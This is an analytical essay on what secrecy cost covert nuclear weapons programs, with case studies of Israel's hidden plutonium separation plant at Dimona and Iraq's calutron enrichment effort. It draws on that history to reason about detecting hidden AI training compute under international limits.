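# The cost of concealment in secret nuclear weapons programs, and what it says about hiding AI training

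## What secrecy costs a nuclear weapons program

A nuclear weapons program is a state's effort to produce the material for a nuclear explosive and build a usable weapon from it. According to Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, at least 29 countries have taken steps toward a nuclear weapon, 19 of them have tried to build one and 10 have succeeded (MIT News, *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*). Several of these states hid their work for years because they feared sanctions or air strikes if other governments found out. To avoid notice, a state may settle for a slower method, a smaller plant or a more expensive supplier. The concealment premium is the money, time and output it gives up by doing so.

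### Two routes to weapons material

The core of a nuclear weapon consists of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to manufacture either one.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20% upward, and weapons usually use about 90%. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass, repeating the process many times. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives an example in which 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium yield only 4 kilograms at 90% and leave 996 kilograms of waste.

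Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 (the common isotope) absorbs neutrons. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called plutonium separation or reprocessing. This avoids the labor of sorting isotopes, but the state needs a reactor, and the used fuel is so radioactive that workers must process it behind heavy shielding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon, and calls either amount a "significant quantity".

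Most of the money in a nuclear weapons program goes into making enriched uranium or plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates that the United States spent $1.89 billion on its bomb program through the end of 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. About 84% went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Other countries' shares will differ, because the Americans were in a hurry and paid for several production methods at once. The plants that make the material are also generally the easiest part of a program to detect, according to the National Academies.

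Production also takes many people. South Africa's secret weapons program reportedly employed about 1,000 people in all, never more than 300 at a time, and thousands more probably worked in the mines and plants that supplied it. The Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need several hundred people, any one of whom could expose the program.

### Enrichment methods and how visible they are

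Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A standard formula gives each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its share of uranium-235. A plant's separative work is the total value of its product and waste minus the value of the uranium that went in, and one unit is one kilogram of this work. For the Academies' example, the formula gives roughly 180 units per kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, or about 4,500 for a significant quantity. The unit is useful for comparing costs because it is the same whatever machine does the work.

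Three methods of enriching uranium matter for the history of secret programs. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium in gas form through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes slightly more readily. Each pass separates very little, so a plant needs a great many passes and pumps that run constantly. The calutron, which separates isotopes with a strong magnet, did much of the wartime enrichment at Oak Ridge. The calutron plant there cost $478 million, and the diffusion plant cost $512 million. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder in which the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall. American engineers gave up on centrifuges during the war because the machines kept breaking down, but a Soviet team that included captured German and Austrian scientists made them work in the 1950s.

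The table compares these methods with the plutonium route. The power figures for diffusion and the small centrifuge plant are 1960 estimates by Union Carbide, a US government contractor. The figures for plants that make ten significant quantities a year come from the National Academies.

| Method | Power | Size | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of megawatts | Enormous | Easy to detect by size, power use and heat |
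| Calutrons | Far more than centrifuges for the same work | Large industrial plant | Much larger routine releases of uranium than from centrifuges |
| Gas centrifuges | About 4 megawatts for a small plant; about 0.3 megawatts for ten significant quantities a year with later machines | About 10,000 square meters for ten significant quantities a year | Comparable to many large commercial or industrial buildings |
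| Reactor and plutonium separation | About 250 megawatts of heat for ten significant quantities a year | Large, with distinctive equipment | Waste heat that satellites can pick up; a telltale gas, krypton-85, from the separation plant |

On these grounds the Academies called it "practically impossible" to hide plutonium production. That was too confident, at least about hiding the reactor. Two years later Israeli jets bombed a reactor in Syria that, as Narang told MIT News, had come "within weeks of the finish line". But it was much smaller than the reactor the Academies had in mind, so it would have made less plutonium.

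In February 1960, long before any country had used centrifuges to make a bomb, three analysts at Union Carbide studied for the US Atomic Energy Commission how hard it would be for another country to build a centrifuge plant in secret. They concluded, in a report since declassified (National Security Archive, 2012), that a small clandestine plant, enough for a few weapons, "would not be too difficult" to build. It would fit in a modest building and be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. They estimated it would take about five years for a highly industrial state such as West Germany or Sweden, six and a half for an intermediate one such as Israel or Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt or Cuba. A non-industrial country would need help from an industrial one and would find it difficult to keep the plant completely secret.

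This was a bold forecast, since the analysts knew of nobody who had yet run even two centrifuges linked together. In 1964 Union Carbide, which by then had working centrifuges, raised its estimates to eight years for an industrial state starting from nothing and five for one that knew something of the American work. For intermediate states, it estimated nine years, or seven with such knowledge. It concluded that non-industrial states could not do it alone.

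Events have borne out both the main finding and the qualification. Pakistan built its secret enrichment plant with designs stolen from a European consortium, and Iran, with Pakistani help, kept its centrifuge program largely secret until 2002. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff noted in 1960 that studies had found the centrifuge route easier than the reactor route "both covertly and overtly". Centrifuges are both the discreet way to enrich uranium and the cheap way, so a state that has mastered them can hide its program without settling for a worse method. A state that hasn't must either buy the technology abroad, which risks exposure, or use an older and worse method.

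### What inspectors looked for, before and after 1991

How hard a state must work to hide a weapons program depends on who is looking for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The obligation covered all such material, and governments negotiating the standard agreement rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what a state had reported. But for twenty years inspectors only checked the books against the material at declared facilities and did not search for undeclared ones.

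That habit ended after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors uncovered a large weapons program in Iraq. The program had gone "virtually undetected" by the IAEA's annual visits to declared sites (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Some of the work had taken place close to the research sites that were under safeguards (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995).

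In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can voluntarily add to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol must report on every stage of its nuclear fuel cycle, including research and waste, and on its trade in specialized equipment. It must also let inspectors into more places. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA can ask to visit an undeclared location with 24 hours' notice, or a declared facility with two hours' notice for certain inspections. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for particles. This method is sensitive, and the National Academies cite traces of highly enriched uranium found at an Iranian centrifuge facility. With both the agreement and the protocol in force, the IAEA aims to judge whether a country has any undeclared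 nuclear material, as well as whether all the declared material is there.

According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025, but the protocol is voluntary, and a government can stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021. Programs in the 1970s and 1980s had to fool foreign intelligence services but hardly had to worry about inspectors, as long as they kept their secret work out of declared buildings. The same secrecy would probably cost more today in a country that lets inspectors use the protocol in full.

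### Sprinting, sheltering and hiding

Some states had no need to keep their nuclear weapons programs secret. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Narang sorts programs by strategy. Sprinters build as fast as they can, more or less openly, because nobody can stop them. He lists the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea pursued the bomb while protected by a major power that tolerated the program for its own reasons. Hiders work in secret because they lack a protector and are too weak to build openly. They include Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and South Africa, of which only South Africa finished a weapon. Hedgers, such as Japan, develop much of the capability but stop short of building a bomb.

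*Seeking the Bomb* (Shaw, 2022), a review of Narang's book of the same name, explains why a government hides its nuclear weapons program. Once it has decided to build a weapon, the government considers whether others could stop it by force or economic pressure, and then whether a great power has a motive to look away. If it is vulnerable and no great power has such a motive, it hides the program, expecting "a violent fate if discovered", and puts secrecy ahead of speed. Narang, who was still writing the book, told MIT News in 2017 (*Making sense of nuclear threats*) that the need to hide "forces inefficiencies into the process" and gives other countries time to find the program. He did not quantify the inefficiencies.

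Reviewers have questioned Narang's model. He reports that it classifies over 85% of the historical cases correctly, but in a review, Switzer (2024) calls it a heuristic rather than a testable statistical model. One of Switzer's objections is that the model depends on whether a state has a signed defense pact, when what matters is whether the state believes its protector will honor it. Abdul Moiz Khan, who reviewed *Seeking the Bomb* at a research center in Islamabad, disputes that Pakistan had shelter at all, since the United States cut off aid to it in 1979.

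Narang's labels are a poor guide to which programs bore the burden of concealment. Israel had a major power's protection and still hid its plutonium separation plant. Iran, which Narang has classed as a hedger, built an enrichment plant under a mountain. Measuring the burden of secrecy requires looking at individual plants and purchases.

### The concealment premium

States have paid for secrecy in five main ways, often in combination:

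- an inferior method, as when a state enriches uranium with calutrons because it cannot get centrifuges discreetly;
- a small or buried plant, which yields less or costs more to build;
- indirect purchases, where middlemen charge for their silence and the buyer can hardly complain about faulty goods;
- disguise, meaning buildings and cover stories that make a plant look like something else;
- a secret first stage, in which a state learns on a pilot plant too small to supply an arsenal and expands later in the open.

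To compare such different things one needs a common measure. The concealment premium is the cost of a unit of output when the work is hidden, divided by its cost when the work is open:

**premium = (hidden cost ÷ hidden output) ÷ (open cost ÷ open output)**

The natural unit of output is the separative work unit for an enrichment plant and the kilogram of plutonium for a reactor. If a hidden plant costs twice as much as an open one and produces half as much, each unit costs four times as much, so the premium is 4. A premium of 1 means that secrecy added nothing to the cost per unit. The ratio includes delay only if it is based on how much each program would have produced by a fixed date. Otherwise it is clearer to give the lost years separately.

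It is hard to establish what a secret program cost, because such programs seldom publish accounts, and harder still to estimate what an open one would have cost, because nobody built it. Iraq, for example, used calutrons to enrich uranium. The National Academies thought it highly unlikely that a state would choose calutrons for secret work unless it could not obtain centrifuges. If Iraq could not have obtained centrifuges openly either, then some of the money wasted on calutrons was due to technical backwardness or export controls rather than secrecy. Some states could not have run an open program at all, because an enemy would have bombed it.

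The premium does not include the risk of discovery. If a plant is discovered before it produces anything, its whole cost is lost and there is no output from which to calculate a cost per unit. A government deciding whether to hide a program has to weigh that risk as well as the premium, and a program with a low premium can still be a very bad bet.

People who propose international limits on AI training ask about the premium for secrecy because they face a similar problem. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power of specialized chips, and a limit on compute would do little if a party could train a larger model in an undeclared data center. If hiding makes compute several times as expensive, or takes years longer, a cheater can do less with a given budget than it could openly, and inspectors have more time to find it. If hiding adds only a few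 percent, the limit has to depend almost entirely on detection.

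## Israel's concealment of plutonium separation at Dimona

Israel kept a plutonium separation plant hidden from the American scientists who visited its nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, almost every year from 1961 to 1969. Construction of the site began in about 1958, and the United States found out about the reactor there in 1960. Much of the evidence comes from American records that Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear program, and William Burr have published through the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

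### A secret inside a secret

In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of whether Israel could develop the means to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defense ministry. According to Cohen and Burr (2015), Peres thought Israel should buy as complete a package as possible from abroad instead of developing everything itself. France agreed to supply one in a secret deal signed in October 1957. In 1959 Norway quietly sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The United States also openly gave Israel a small research reactor, at Soreq, which helped camouflage the larger project.

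According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), Israel ordered the separation plant directly from a French company, Saint-Gobain, outside its official deal with the French government. Saint-Gobain kept working after President Charles de Gaulle ended his government's involvement in 1960. Very few people in either country knew about the plant, so an American could have learned all about the French reactor and still missed the plant that made it useful for weapons.

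### How Washington found the reactor

American officials failed to follow up several early clues. In April 1958 the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned an "experimental reactor" to an American diplomat, but analysts assumed he meant the one at Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official about the heavy water, but the memorandum never reached senior officials at the State Department or the US Atomic Energy Commission. Officials finally followed up a clue from the summer of 1960, when an employee of the company installing the Soreq reactor told the embassy in Tel Aviv that the French were building a much bigger one near Beersheba. An official post-mortem in January 1961 concluded that Washington could have understood what Israel was doing at least a year sooner from information it already had.

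Israeli officials had been improvising explanations of the site for visitors. On a helicopter flight in 1960, the American ambassador's party asked about the large construction site below, and their host said it was a textile plant. "That was our story at the time," he explained that December. Others called it a metallurgical research center, a weather station or an agricultural experiment. After newspapers reported on the site, Ben-Gurion told parliament on December 21 that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. This was a much better cover story because it explained nearly everything a visitor could see.

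American analysts did not believe Israel's account of the reactor at first. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), intelligence staff reasoned that the secrecy, the size of the reactor dome and the heavy power lines pointed to plutonium production for weapons. They put the reactor's most likely heat output at 100 megawatts, about four times what Israel later declared. A CIA estimate of December 8 also named plutonium for weapons as at least one major purpose.

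On December 2 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which pooled the work of several agencies, reported that the project included a "plutonium separation plant", but did not explain how it knew. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, call this the only known American intelligence report to say so outright. From 1961 until at least 1967, intelligence estimates assumed that Israel had no such plant and would need a new political decision to build one. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, are puzzled by the change and suggest that perhaps only a few people ever saw the finding. The record is also incomplete, because censors have removed the passage on French help from the CIA's estimate of December 8.

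### The American visits

Two Atomic Energy Commission scientists, Ulysses Staebler and J. W. Croach, made the first visit to Dimona in May 1961 and reported that nothing had been concealed from them. A second visit followed in 1962. President John F. Kennedy wanted stricter inspections, and in April 1963 his ambassador asked for full access twice a year. Ben-Gurion offered annual visits like those already made, according to a State Department memorandum reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. His successor, Levi Eshkol, agreed that summer to "periodic visits". In 2025 Cohen and Burr counted eight visits, one fewer than in their earlier work.

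From 1964 the visitors usually came in teams of three, and they included reactor engineers and people who knew how plutonium plants work. Eshkol insisted that they were invited guests, not inspectors. JTA's *Washington Leak on Visit to Dimona's Atomic Reactor Irks Israel* reported that when one visit leaked to the American press, Israel complained that the leak broke an understanding to keep the visits secret.

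Israel had plenty of time to prepare for visits to Dimona. It issued the invitation for the January 1964 visit about six weeks ahead. The State Department then asked for a visit in October 1964, but Eshkol put off answering until December, when he set a date eight weeks later. Cohen and Burr found that staff at Dimona spent weeks before each visit preparing the site's appearance. The short notice given under today's Additional Protocol would not allow that.

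The table sets out four of the visits, using the teams' own reports.

| Visit | Time at Dimona | What Israel refused | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | One Saturday, over 11 hours | A second day; photographs | Research was Israel's present intention |
| January 1965 | One Saturday, about 10½ hours | A Friday start; a late evening; photographs; questions about uranium bought abroad | No near-term possibility of a weapons program |
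| April 1966 | One Saturday | Nothing, according to the team | No evidence of making weapons material or intending to |
| April 1967 | Saturday visit | Wiping surfaces for samples | No separation plant existed or was under construction |

Few of Dimona's workers were there during the visits because they were scheduled for Saturday, the Jewish sabbath. In 1965 the escort officer told the team that a Friday visit would be difficult because too many people would still be at work. The first of these visits continued after dark, and the U.S. Inspection Team's *Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964) records that the team examined some buildings by flashlight. They could not get to every part of every building. Howard Brown (1965), an Atomic Energy Commission manager who sent the next report to Congress, acknowledged the same gap. That report recommended a look at the "shop"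 area, which no visiting team had examined.

The teams did look for plutonium separation. Ben-Gurion had told Kennedy in 1961 that Israel planned a small pilot plant for it. In 1964 the Israelis showed the Americans the concrete room meant for the plant and said they had postponed it indefinitely because of rising costs. The 1966 team found air filters stored in the room. The abandoned pilot plant probably helped the deception, because it explained an interest in plutonium that might otherwise have looked suspicious and let visitors check a room with no plant in it.

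In 1966 the team also tried to account for all the uranium at Dimona. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) lists 40.96 tonnes received and 40.98 tonnes accounted for, based partly on the team's count and partly on Israeli records. The Israeli records showed that the reactor had produced about 8% of its possible output over the previous year. The plant that turned uranium ore into metal had sand on the floor and rusting machinery.

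But the accounts covered only uranium that Israel admitted having at Dimona. American intelligence believed Israel had also bought 80 to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Argentina, and nobody at the site admitted knowing where it was. The reactor held about eight tonnes of uranium, so the Argentine purchase could have filled it several times. The team recognized that if the reactor usually stood idle, Israel could run extra uranium through it between visits without detection. It judged deliberate deception unlikely, but allowed a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit.

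### How good is the evidence for the deception?

The separation plant almost certainly existed. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona worker, described the site's secrets to the London *Sunday Times* in 1986. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, then confirmed that the French had helped design Dimona as a complete weapons complex with a large underground separation plant. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, report that Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues in September 1963 that he feared American visitors would discover the plant, which was then under construction. They describe the plant as six stories deep. The French journalist Pierre Péan dated its completion to about 1965 and the start of plutonium production to late 1965 or 1966.

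The best-known details of the deception have weaker support. In *The Samson Option*, Hersh (1991) reported that the Israelis built a false control room whose instruments appeared to show a 24-megawatt reactor running. Bunk, a history website, repeats this and adds that false walls hid the elevators down to the plant. Cohen and Burr note that Hersh's account of the control room came from anonymous Israeli sources. The American reports can't settle whether the room was fake, because visitors who had seen a convincing fake would have described it as real.

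Indirect evidence suggests that somebody falsified the operating records. In April 1967 the team calculated that the used fuel in the storage pool held about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium and the fuel in the reactor about 6 kilograms, none of it yet extracted. Yet within weeks, as war with Egypt approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices around plutonium cores from Dimona. Unless the team's count was badly wrong, that plutonium must have come from fuel it did not know about. So the reactor had very likely done far more work than the logs showed, whether or not Israel used a false control room.

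### Was Washington deceived, or did it choose not to press?

The visiting scientists seem to have been sincerely mistaken. Their hosts answered questions, let them count uranium and laughed when one of them copied the site map. The scientists were also looking for signs that Israel had changed its plans. In 1964 they estimated that after deciding to make a device, Israel would need two or three years to produce the first one, because it would have to build a separation plant. The plant was already being built underground, so this reassuring estimate was worthless. Access to a known site can mislead inspectors because the site's stated purpose explains activity that would look suspicious around a hidden building in empty desert. At Dimona, the reactor explained the trucks, guards and power lines. Each visit that found nothing also made the next team more confident.

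Officials above the scientists had more reason to doubt. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, was convinced that Israel wanted nuclear weapons and thought the visiting scientists were mistaken. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told the embassy in early 1965 that he believed Israel had already started a weapons program. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that Israel had finished or would soon finish a separation plant at Dimona, and that the reactor had been running at full capacity. State Department intelligence officials found parts of the story plausible and wanted the next visitors to investigate.

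It isn't clear whether the April team ever saw that report, but the team's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) records that they asked specifically whether Saint-Gobain was designing a separation plant for Israel. Their hosts said no. Cohen and Burr say that nobody knows whether the CIA learned of the company's role before 1986, but the question suggests that someone on the American side at least suspected it. The team also asked to wipe surfaces for samples, which might have picked up traces of plutonium work. Amos de-Shalit, the physicist acting as host, consulted someone and refused, saying that the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The team accepted both answers and wrote that no separation plant existed.

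The United States could have pushed harder for better terms. In December 1964 the State Department told its ambassador to ask for at least two days on site, full access to buildings and records, independent measurements and a check on any plutonium. Eshkol refused all of this, and the Johnson administration did not press him further. According to the visitors' report, the ambassador offered a few weeks later to request more time if they thought it essential, but was otherwise "inclined to leave things as they were".

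The administration had a political reason to accept a short visit. It wanted to tell President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt that Dimona was peaceful, and it briefed the 1965 team accordingly. A tougher inspection might have produced a finding that no one in Washington wanted to pass on to Cairo. Hersh goes further and writes that American leaders at times "willfully ignored" the secret. One of his examples, which Cohen also reports, is that President Dwight Eisenhower saw spy-plane photographs of the excavations in 1958 and did not react. This account rests on a CIA photo analyst's memory, and Cohen and Burr want government records to back it up. The available record supports the more modest charge that successive administrations did not know about the plant, but had good reason to suspect one and declined to fight for an inspection that could have found it.

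### The 1969 understanding

By 1969, officials in Washington were arguing over what to do about a nuclear-armed Israel. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to pressure it. According to Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*, Kissinger, by then national security adviser, told President Richard Nixon in July that Israel would not take the United States seriously unless Washington was ready to withhold something Israel badly needed. Kissinger also thought that keeping the weapons secret would be enough to protect the minimum American interest. The National Security Archive concludes that Nixon opposed pressure and would tolerate the weapons as long as nobody announced them.

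Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in September 1969. No single document sets out its terms, as The Washington Times (2009) reported, so historians have reconstructed them from memoranda and from how both governments behaved afterward. Israel would neither confirm nor deny having nuclear weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it about them. The visits to Dimona ended that year. They had lost their purpose, since a thorough inspection could now only produce evidence that neither government wanted.

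### What the concealment cost

No published figure exists for the cost of the separation plant or for how much of it was spent on concealment. Estimates for the rest of Dimona vary. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter put the reactor at $40 million to $80 million. The embassy gave a lower estimate for the project, $17.8 million in foreign currency plus 29.2 million Israeli pounds. The 1964 visitors estimated about $60 million for the whole site after discussing costs with its director, Manes Pratt. That total presumably left out the separation plant, since Pratt was concealing its existence.

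Pratt said that the site had cost about 20% more than planned and the reactor about 30% more. These overruns should not be counted as the cost of concealment. He blamed much of the expense on strict safety rules, saying that construction might otherwise have been as much as 30% cheaper, and he also used the overrun as his excuse for not building the pilot plant. Not all of the cost of digging the real plant six stories into the ground should be attributed to secrecy either, because Israel feared an Egyptian air strike on Dimona and would have had a good reason to bury the plant even if everyone had known about it.

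The cost of preparing for visitors is easier to bound. In 1967 Dimona employed about 1,200 people and had an annual budget of about $10.3 million, half of it for salaries. If every employee had spent three weeks preparing for each of eight visits, the work would have used 24 weeks of salaries, or about $2.4 million, roughly 4% of the $60 million construction cost. The real figure was probably lower, since most employees can't have known the secret.

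Secrecy probably did not delay the separation plant much either. The reactor first ran in December 1963 and began its full-power test a year later, so there was little used fuel to process before the plant was ready in about 1965. French sources mention some delays in building the plant but do not attribute them to concealment. It is harder to judge how much plutonium Israel gave up to keep the secret. In 1964 American agencies calculated that the reactor could make 6 to 12 kilograms in two years if Israel ran it to produce plutonium. If the logs shown to the 1966 team had been accurate, Israel would have given up most of this for appearances. Israel's 1967 devices suggest that it did not, though it may have slowed or stopped the reactor around visits.

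It is still unclear how Israel paid for Dimona. At a meeting with Eisenhower in December 1960, a Treasury official suggested that tax-deductible donations to Jewish charities in the United States might have helped fund it. That month the French foreign minister told Herter he "assumed the money came from US", which Herter took to mean diverted American aid or private gifts. Neither the official nor the minister offered proof or an amount. Off-budget funding does not in itself make a plant more expensive, and no record shows whether this money cost Israel more than ordinary borrowing would have.

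The diplomatic harm to Israel was mostly minor. An Israeli official thought that annoyance over Dimona might have held up an American food-aid agreement in late 1960, but a development loan went through in the same weeks, although senior officials had agreed to delay it. In 1964 Eshkol, who wanted to keep Nasser guessing, gave in to Johnson and let the United States assure Nasser that Dimona was peaceful. Israel's largest loss may have been a joint nuclear power and desalination plant, which some Israelis expected to get at half price with American help. The project came to nothing, largely because Israel could not reconcile it with Dimona, according to Cohen and Burr. Nobody has estimated the value of that loss, which came as much from Israel's determination to keep a weapons program as from hiding the separation plant.

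On this evidence, concealment probably added little to Dimona's cost, perhaps a few percent beyond whatever Israel spent on disguising the underground works. Keeping the added cost low depended on advantages that few other states have had. A French company supplied the whole separation plant and kept quiet about it, and a friendly country did the inspections and accepted Israel's rules. Israel may not have been able to build Dimona openly. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

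## Iraq's choice of calutrons to enrich uranium

Iraq spent the 1980s trying to enrich uranium in secret with calutrons, a method the United States had given up for bulk enrichment soon after the Second World War. By January 1991 it had nearly finished the buildings of two large plants and begun running machines in one of them, apparently without any foreign government recognizing what the plants were for. No foreign company had sold Iraq a complete weapons plant, whereas one had sold Israel its separation plant. Israel had also already bombed an Iraqi reactor. Iraq seems to have accepted a bad method in order to stay hidden, though the records of how it made the choice are ambiguous.

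### How a calutron works

The physicist Ernest Lawrence developed the calutron at the University of California in the early 1940s. The machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them in a beam through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the beam, and the heavier isotope follows a slightly wider curve than the lighter one. After half a turn, the two isotopes land in separate collecting pockets.

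The gap between the places where the two isotopes land equals the radius of the curve times their relative difference in mass. Uranium-238 is only about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so a curve with a radius of one meter separates them by only about 1.3 centimeters. A stronger beam carries more uranium but tends to spread, which mixes the isotopes again, so one machine produces very little. Albright and Hibbs (1991) write in *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* that a typical calutron might collect several hundred milligrams of uranium-235 a day. At 300 milligrams a day, a single machine would need about 200 years to collect enough for a significant quantity, so a weapons program needs dozens or hundreds of machines. The program also needs a second stage, because the first seldom enriches uranium enough for a weapon.

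Calutrons work in batches. About 90% of the uranium fed into a machine misses the collectors and ends up on the inside walls. After some weeks, workers have to stop the machine, take it apart and recover the uranium chemically, which is slow and messy. The magnets and beams also use a lot of electricity. According to Albright and Hibbs, a plant making 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would need well over 50 megawatts, most of which would turn into heat.

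The wartime plant at Oak Ridge had more than 1,100 calutrons and employed nearly 25,000 people at its peak. By mid-1945 gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper, and the United States began closing the calutron plant soon after the war ended. It kept a few machines to purify isotopes for medicine and research. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995) describes how the government published most of the technical details between 1949 and the mid-1950s because it believed no country would use the method to make weapons material.

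### From Osirak to Tarmiya

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start. The attack cost Iraq $750 million in hard currency, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). Both men had taken part in the inspections that uncovered Iraq's calutrons.

Saddam Hussein responded by hiding the nuclear program and giving it more money. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, recounts that Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him not to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would confirm everyone's suspicions and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

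The fullest account of what followed is *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* by Albright (1997), who took part in the inspections and used captured Iraqi documents. In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared enrichment methods. They ranked calutrons first and gaseous diffusion second, and thought centrifuges were too difficult for Iraq at the time. The team did not separate uranium isotopes until January 1986, more than four years later.

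In 1987 Iraq contracted with a Yugoslav state company to build its first production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris about 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. Later that year it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of the capital. Iraq says it formally decided to make nuclear weapons only in 1988, with the first due in the summer of 1991.

Davis and Kay report that the main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 calutrons. When the bombing began in January 1991, 8 were running and workers were assembling 17 more. With its full set of calutrons working as designed, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. They estimate that Tarmiya cost $2 billion to $3 billion, not counting the duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. They thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

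Albright's later account gives a lower estimate of Tarmiya's capacity than the early inspectors did. An Iraqi plan from 1987 expected about 12.7 kilograms a year from natural uranium, once all 70 calutrons in the main hall and 20 smaller ones for the second stage were running. In November 1990, their best month, the eight working machines produced about 150 grams of uranium with an average enrichment of 4%, roughly 5% of what they should have produced. The early inspectors overestimated the plant partly because they misread an Iraqi figure for the share of time that similar machines at Tuwaitha spent collecting uranium. Albright thinks Tarmiya could not have made its first 15 kilograms from natural uranium before the middle of 1993, and probably would have needed another year or two.

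Iraq's leaders may not have known how badly the work was going. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, told The Washington Times (2003) that a 1990 report to Saddam was worded so cleverly that a reader could have mistaken a couple of grams of enriched uranium for a couple of kilograms. Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, said that Jafar's team had once enriched a minute quantity to a high level to quiet its critics. Former colleagues have accused Hamza of exaggerating his own role, but Albright found that the production records fit this story. In an open program, foreign partners or visiting scientists might have noticed the poor results sooner. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) describes "gross inefficiencies" in the program but also concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years after the attack on Osirak.

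In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, hoping to have one weapon within six months. Bombing also stopped this effort. Iraq probably would not have needed to take fuel that inspectors regularly counted if it had had a productive enrichment plant.

### What the program cost

Davis and Kay estimated that the equipment and personnel in Iraq's whole nuclear program from 1981 to 1991 were worth $5 billion to $10 billion. They put the staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, the same numbers Kay had given the US Senate in October 1991, only five months after inspections began. Reiter repeats the $10 billion figure and compares it with about $400 million before the attack on Osirak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of inspection reports,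 gives $4 billion to $8 billion for the calutron plants alone.

Later figures tend to be lower. Albright estimates that all of Iraq's enrichment work, on at least five methods, cost "more than $1 billion". The Iraq Survey Group was a US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. *Nuclear*, part of its report, counts "several thousand personnel" when the program ended in early 1991. An Iraqi document that inspectors seized in 1991 gives the price of the buildings at Tarmiya.

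| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay | Whole nuclear program, 1981–1991 | $5–10 billion |
| FAS | Calutron plants | $4–8 billion |
| Davis and Kay | Tarmiya | $2–3 billion |
| Albright | All enrichment work | More than $1 billion |
| Iraqi document cited by Albright | Buildings and power station at Tarmiya | About $165 million |

The FAS figure seems much too high. It is based on a comparison with the wartime calutron plant at Oak Ridge, which cost about $5 billion in 1990 dollars, but Oak Ridge had more than 1,100 calutrons and Tarmiya would have had 90.

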